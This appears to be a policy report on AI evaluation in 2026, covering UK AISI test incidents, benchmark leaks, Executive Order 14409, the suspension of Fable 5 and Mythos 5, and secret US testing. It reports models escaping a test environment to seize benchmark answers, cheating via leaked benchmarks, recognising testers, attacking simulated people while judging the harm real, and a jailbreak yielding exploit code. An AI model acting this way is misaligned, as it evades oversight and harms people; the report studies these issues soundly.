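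The incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face was different because the models broke out of their test environment. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that they were trying to get the solution to a benchmark and describes an attempted hack, whereas PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that they "compromised" the platform.

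UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after its own incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute could resume most testing. It had tightened control of internet access, added monitoring of tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. Testers must now justify internet access instead of getting it by default. The institute also promised extra checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way.

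These changes are sensible, but they alter what the tests measure. A real attacker can use the whole internet, so an agent restricted to approved websites may score lower than it would if an attacker were using it. To compare a score from October with one from June, the institute will need to allow for the new restrictions, as it did when it raised its token limit.

### Whether models behave differently in a test

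A test result is valid only if the model would behave much the same outside the test. The International Network warns that a model's behaviour may change when something in the prompt suggests a test. Testers can search transcripts for places where a model mentions being tested, but a model may react to such a clue without mentioning it, and researchers do not yet have a good way to measure that.

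It is difficult to hide the clues that reveal a test. In April 2026, UK AISI put an open-source agent in a closed environment and tried to conceal where it was. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that the agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. This shows that an agent can recognise its testers, but not that it would then act differently.

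*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied that question by recreating the test from the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, as it had in the original incident, but gave invalid reasons.

To test whether Mythos 5 attacked only because it mistakenly believed the people were not real, the researchers asked it directly about the same situations. It frequently attacked even in cases where, when asked, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

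The experiment is limited because the researchers could study the attacks safely only in another simulation. Even so, it weakens a common defence of bad test results, that the model knew nothing was at stake. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This also matters for later results, such as UK AISI's report in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

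A model that behaves well because it recognises a test is harder to detect, because the transcript may contain nothing suspicious. Testers can make their environments more realistic, but after the summer's accidents they also have to keep those environments sealed off. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that an environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

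### Leaked questions and easy benchmarks

Models can also find answers to test questions that have leaked. Scale AI found that some models used search tools to look up the benchmarks they were working on. CAISI reports that their performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of those benchmarks. Testers can spot such searches in transcripts, but they cannot tell from transcripts whether a model memorised an answer during training, so they need questions that the model cannot have seen.

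Benchmarks also stop being useful when they become too easy for models. If two models get 97 and 99 questions right out of 100, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +6 points, so the test cannot rank them. A few errors in the answer key could account for the gap. UK AISI reported in December 2025 that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. At that rate, a benchmark that takes a year to write and check could be out of date by the time it is ready.

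Harder questions solve this problem but make progress harder to track, because 60% on a new test cannot be compared directly with 95% on an old one. Testers can make the scores comparable by giving some AI models both tests and fitting a statistical model like the one in AI 800-3.

### Published tests and secret tests

Anyone can repeat a published test, but developers can also train on it, either deliberately or by collecting it along with the rest of the web. Keeping a test secret prevents this, but then outsiders cannot check whether the questions were fair or the marking correct. The tests in the American testing framework of June 2026 are the most secret, since they are classified.

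As a compromise, CAISI suggests that testers publish data on a representative sample of tasks and keep the rest private. Suppose an institute has 300 questions, publishes a random 100 and keeps the other 200 private. Outsiders can rerun the public questions and check them for mistakes, and the institute can compare a model's scores on the two sets to detect leaks. If a model gets 85% on the public questions and 70% on the private ones, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 5 to 25 points, which is good evidence that the model had seen some of the public questions or very similar ones.

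Outsiders still have to trust the institute about the private questions, and these do not stay private indefinitely. Testing a closed model through its developer's service sends the questions to the developer's computers, so the institute also has to trust the developer not to keep them. Replacing the questions regularly limits the damage, but the institute then has to keep writing new ones.

Publishing transcripts makes results easier to check. When users of SWE-bench Verified discovered that agents could find later fixes in a project's history, outsiders could use the published transcripts to assess how much this had affected the rankings. Testers who cannot publish transcripts can still disclose their settings and how they looked for cheating. CAISI also suggests giving out solutions only on request, so they are less likely to end up in training data.

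Another option is to let a trusted outsider see the secret material. UK AISI said in August that it intended to have METR, the non-profit evaluator, independently review its incident, and Anthropic was preparing transcripts for METR when it found its fourth case. An institute could do the same for routine tests by having an outside laboratory rerun a sample in confidence. This would show whether the results were reproducible while keeping the questions secret, but the public would have to trust both organisations because it couldn't check the results itself.

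In September 2026, the UK prime minister committed to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. UK AISI followed on 12 October with *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The institute argues that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing its risks, and that risks now appear earlier, while developers are still building a model. The paper sets out the technical practices and controls that the institute considers most urgent, and invites developers to help refine them. These are voluntary, but the institute hopes they could later inform formal technical standards.

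## 2026: classified testing before release in the United States

While NIST was drafting its measurement guidance in public, the White House was making the most important American tests classified. The Trump administration had prioritised fast innovation over safeguards, partly to stay ahead of China. In spring 2026 it began to want access to new models before their release, mainly because some could now find and exploit software flaws on their own.

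### The models that changed minds

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. At first it gave the model only to a limited group of companies and organisations, which used it to look for security flaws.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published detailed results on the model in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which covers two kinds of test. In the first, models had to break into isolated practice systems. No model could complete any of AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at these tasks 73% of the time, with five attempts at each task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

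The second kind of test simulates an attack on a whole network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the 32-step corporate attack that UK AISI and CAISI later used on Kimi K3. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its performance was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. It did not finish a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers on the way. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well it could attack the equipment itself.

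The model made only ten attempts at the corporate attack, so its true chance of finishing could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps completed is better evidence of progress because it also reflects how far the failed attempts got. The simulated networks had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

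Other results suggested that this was not unique to one model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished the corporate attack in three of ten attempts, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that it completed about as many steps on average as Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the corporate attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three. This improvement matters for pre-release testing because a developer could submit one version and later release a stronger one.

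In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months, which would nearly triple it in a year. By February 2026, it had lowered the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which would mean an almost sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that faster trend. The estimates are uncertain because only six of the tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more.

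### New agreements, and an argument about vetting

On 5 May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release and to research AI security. The agreements also allow testing after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. CAISI had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the new administration's priorities, so it now had voluntary agreements with five large developers.

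CAISI was in a poor position to use this access. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, had lost the job of director in April after four days, and Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July.

The White House was meanwhile considering a proposal for the government to vet all new models before they reached the market, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The New York Times first reported the proposal. Some officials wanted the government to see models first but not have the power to block them. A separate plan would have required the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them.

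The officials who wanted access without a veto largely prevailed. An earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days to examine a model. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected that draft because he feared it would stifle innovation. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March, reportedly dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days.

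### What Executive Order 14409 says

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave three bodies 60 days to design the tests: the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, had only a consultative role.

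The first of Section 3's three parts directs the agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. On a strict reading, the director therefore sets the threshold, but the order doesn't clearly state who decides whether a particular model meets it.

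The second part describes a voluntary framework with three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is a covered frontier model.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

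The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be some time before the public does. This early access resembles what Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. A bank or power company that gets a model with strong hacking abilities early can use it to find and repair flaws in its own systems. The order also set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to check reports of such flaws and distribute the fixes.

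The third part states that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory system of licences, preclearance or permits for new models. The order doesn't explain what happens if the government finds a serious danger or hasn't finished when the 30 days are up. Under the order as written, the developer could still release the model.

The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping people make biological weapons would not qualify as a covered frontier model. CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. The Congressional Research Service says the order provides no new money, and that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers.

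### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government restricted a model before the new tests existed. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, with strong safeguards against hacking. It also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

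Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the letter. Most of what the public knows therefore comes from Anthropic.

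Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had worked with the US government, UK AISI and others for weeks before the launch, and together they had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. No tester had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

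Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same problems to other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit.

If that is right, the jailbreak added little to what attackers could already do. NIST's earlier guidance on marginal risk recommended making this comparison. But officials may have had information they didn't share, and they had a reason to act quickly, since withdrawing a model afterwards can't undo a cyberattack. Critics also asked whether Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had influenced the decision, which allies of the administration denied.

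The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

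The episode showed that months of cooperation had not produced an agreed definition of a serious failure. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has since begun to draft one. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Companies benefit from criteria that make their own failures look minor, so a government would need to check the scores itself.

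Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reports that the White House limits cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5 in late June. The NSA was then three weeks into the 60 days it had to design the benchmark.

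### The unpublished framework

The White House announced in early August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it did not publish the text. The benchmark and the threshold are classified, but the order does not classify the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, an official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

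On 4 August, officials went through the document at the White House with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Neither allied governments nor companies without an invitation learned anything directly, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that the White House did not let attendees scan or photograph the final version, so they have had to rely on memory.

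Most of what is known about the contents comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters, especially for Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).

| Question | Executive order | Framework, according to unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, with no clear definition of either |
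| Who reviews them? | The NSA director makes the determination, after consulting others | Officials from various parts of the administration |
| Which version should developers submit? | Not specified | One as close as possible to public release |
| How does the government protect the model? | Rules on confidentiality, security and insider risk | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
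| Does it cover open-weight models? | Not mentioned | No, and it does not restrict them after release |
| Must companies report incidents publicly? | Not mentioned | It has no process for this |

One source told Axios that the definition of a covered model amounted to the government saying "you know what I mean". A company with a model near the frontier may therefore not know whether to submit it. Asking for models that are close to release should help avoid the problem the British and American institutes had in 2024, when OpenAI gave them an early version of o1 that made mistakes with its tools. But it leaves less time to fix any problems the testers find.

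The limits on employees' access are unclear. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interprets them as allowing a developer's own staff only limited use of the model during the review. If this reading is right, the framework would restrict companies' internal use of unreleased models, which most rules do not cover. Such use has become a practical concern because an unreleased OpenAI model was involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

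The framework excludes open-weight models, so it doesn't apply to the Chinese models that worry Washington most. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Kimi K3. Another source said it depends on companies wanting the American government's "good graces", which Chinese developers don't need. American agencies can still test such models after release, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

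In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted to see "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

### The lawsuit

On 7 August, the non-profit Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework's text, legal basis, terms of participation and participants' names, and asked for a fast answer. Its court filing, *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), argues that the value of the records "is measured in weeks" because new models were already going through the review. Congress also had to decide as soon as the end of September whether to renew legal protections that the government says a related programme needs.

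The group sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists the Treasury, the Commerce Department, and the White House's cyber and science offices as defendants, but not the NSA.

The government soon released 132 pages but blacked out nearly everything. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two senior officials involved in the discussions. Protect Democracy said in mid-September that it expected to soon agree a timetable for further releases.

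More than two dozen other organisations from the left and right signed a letter to Trump on 9 September, which Semafor first reported. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) praises the administration's efforts on AI but insists that the framework "must be public".

### How CAISI lost ground

The order gave the NSA and the Treasury work that overlapped with CAISI's. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported from unnamed sources that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises that report, which named the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials behind the pause. The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Some officials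 complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

Members of both parties objected. Republican Senator Ted Budd valued the NSA's expertise but saw a separate need for open research. In Budd (2026), *CAISI Letter*, he asked the White House to let the NSA and CAISI work together and to let CAISI publish where possible, since its findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. Khanna, the House Democrat who objected to the missing political tests of Chinese models, also asked why CAISI had removed documents about its agreements with developers.

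Despite the pause, CAISI published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. It had also recently been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), adopting Trump's preferred term for AI. It had no permanent director, and its annual budget of $10 million was about an eighth of UK AISI's.

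The same report raised doubts about the centre's independence. Two anonymous former government officials said CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political staff could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI.

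Informal reporting lines are hard for outsiders to assess because they leave the official structure unchanged. CAISI remains part of the Commerce Department, and there is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result. But it now publishes neither its methods nor its scores, so readers have less chance of noticing if someone changed a finding.

In October, Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. The appointment moved AI policy further from the Commerce Department, where both Biden and Trump had placed the government's main point of contact for AI developers.

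### "Rejected or pulled back"

The government may be using these reviews to stop releases. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported in Axios on 6 December that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". It said that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

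The report doesn't name the models, their developers or the legal power officials used. "Pulled back" might refer partly to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, whose restrictions were already public. If there are others, the reviews are much closer to a licensing system than the order's text suggests. Section 3 doesn't authorise compulsory licences, but it leaves other powers in place, such as the export controls the government used against Anthropic. After the events of June, a developer might withdraw a model in response to a private request rather than wait for a formal order.

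VandeHei also gave an example of how the NSA uses early information. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken any encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all three companies paused it.

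The NSA then issued a public warning and guidelines for moving to stronger encryption. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. VandeHei called the cooperation "smart, proactive thinking".

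### Are the classified tests repeatable, reproducible and standardised?

The tests could be **repeatable**. The NSA can run the same tasks on the same model as often as it likes, and may well do so, but it has published no margin of error, number of attempts or token budget. These details matter most for a model close to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60% on a set of 100 tasks drawn from a much larger stock, and a model would solve 58% of the whole stock. The model would reach 60% on more than a third of such sets, so chance would often decide whether it became a covered frontier model.

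The token budget could matter even more, as UK AISI found when it raised its own limit. A threshold has a consistent meaning only if the NSA also fixes such settings. The NSA will also have to change the tasks as models master them.

No one outside the classified system can **reproduce** the results, because they can't see the written method. Another agency with the right clearances could repeat the tests, though there is no public sign that one has. A developer that disputed its designation would have trouble showing that a task was faulty, as some were in the International Network's joint exercises.

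As far as outsiders can tell, the system is only partly **standardised**. A single benchmark for all participating developers would be more standardised than the EU and state laws, which let each developer choose its own tests. However, the reported definitions are vague, participation is voluntary and the reviewers come from several offices. Two similar models could be treated differently because only one of the companies volunteered. NSPM-11 called for standardised test methods for national security, but if officials have written any, they have not made them public.

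The classified tests might still be more valid than public ones. UK AISI's simulations did not include well-defended networks. The NSA knows how skilled states attack such networks, so it could build more realistic tasks. Without published results, outsiders cannot check whether it has.

### How much needs to be secret?

There are good reasons to keep the test itself secret. Its tasks could leak into training data, and realistic ones might reveal flaws or techniques that the NSA uses in its own operations. A public list of what a model could attack would also help criminals before defenders had repaired their systems. The White House has argued that national security tests may contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*. VandeHei adds that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff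 to test top models and handle an encryption crisis. But CAISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards and Kimi K3's hacking ability only months earlier, so the claim may be true only of the encryption crisis.

The case for keeping the rules secret is much weaker, because an attacker would gain little from learning who reviews a model, what "state-of-the-art" means, how a company can appeal or what happens after 30 days. UK AISI keeps its test questions private but still publishes many scores and describes the limits of its tests.

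Smaller developers have a commercial reason to object. They told Nolan they feared customers would come to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Companies with open-weight models don't know whether they could submit one for review. But they avoid the cost and delay of a review, which could help them catch up with the leaders.

Groups that usually disagree about regulation have criticised the framework's secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that could prove more arbitrary than Biden's policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, said that a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants the testing run by a civilian agency whose decisions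 people can question.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubts that the agencies are ready. CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and the Treasury knows about threats to banks but has little experience of wider AI risks. The institute wants Congress to set testing standards and establish who is accountable.

### Separating the standard-setter from the assessor

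The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the order lets the NSA director both set the standard and decide whether each model meets it, so nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch a mistake. It proposes a way to check the tests without publishing them.

The proposal would give the assessment to federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These non-profit laboratories work for the government under long-term contracts, already have secure buildings and technical staff, and do not depend on money from AI developers. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. NIST would separately publish criteria for trusted partners, so that a hospital or power company could check whether it qualified for early access.

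A centre could check whether the NSA's results are reproducible by rerunning a sample of its tests from the written method and reporting, even if only in confidence, how closely the two sets of results agreed. This would do less for political independence, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the centres and already pays for much of their work. An extra assessment would also take up some of the 30 days, unless the centres tested models at the same time as the NSA.
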